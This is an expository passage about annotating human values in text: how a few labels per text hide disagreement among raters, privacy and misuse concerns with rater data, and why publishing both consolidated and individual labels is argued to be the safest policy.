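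Even when individual labels are kept, a few per text reveal little about how divided people are. If 40% of people see a value in a text, the chance that none of three annotators marks it is 0.6³, or 22%, and the chance that at least two of them do is 35%. Depending on who labels it, the same text could look undisputed or get a majority label that most people would disagree with. Averaging over many similar texts helps a model with this problem, but it doesn't show how divided people are about one particular text.

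Privacy is another concern, since ratings of political and religious posts reveal something about the rater. Epstein and colleagues share their data only case by case for this reason. They also warn that a model of how people perceive values could help advertisers target them, or could be used to create feeds that show them only values they already hold.

Whether to consolidate labels or keep every annotator's answer depends on why the annotators disagree. When the cause is slips or unclear boundaries, a consolidated label is better, because keeping every answer would teach a model to reproduce mistakes. When annotators read the situation differently, consolidation removes correct information. Nobody knows the cause when the labels come in, so the safest policy is to publish both the consolidated and the individual labels. If only the majority label is published, nobody can recover the individual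 ones.

The 2023 arguments come with each crowdworker's labels, which made the study by Homayounirad and colleagues possible. The 2024 files contain one set of labels per sentence, so outside researchers can't examine where the value scholars disagreed.
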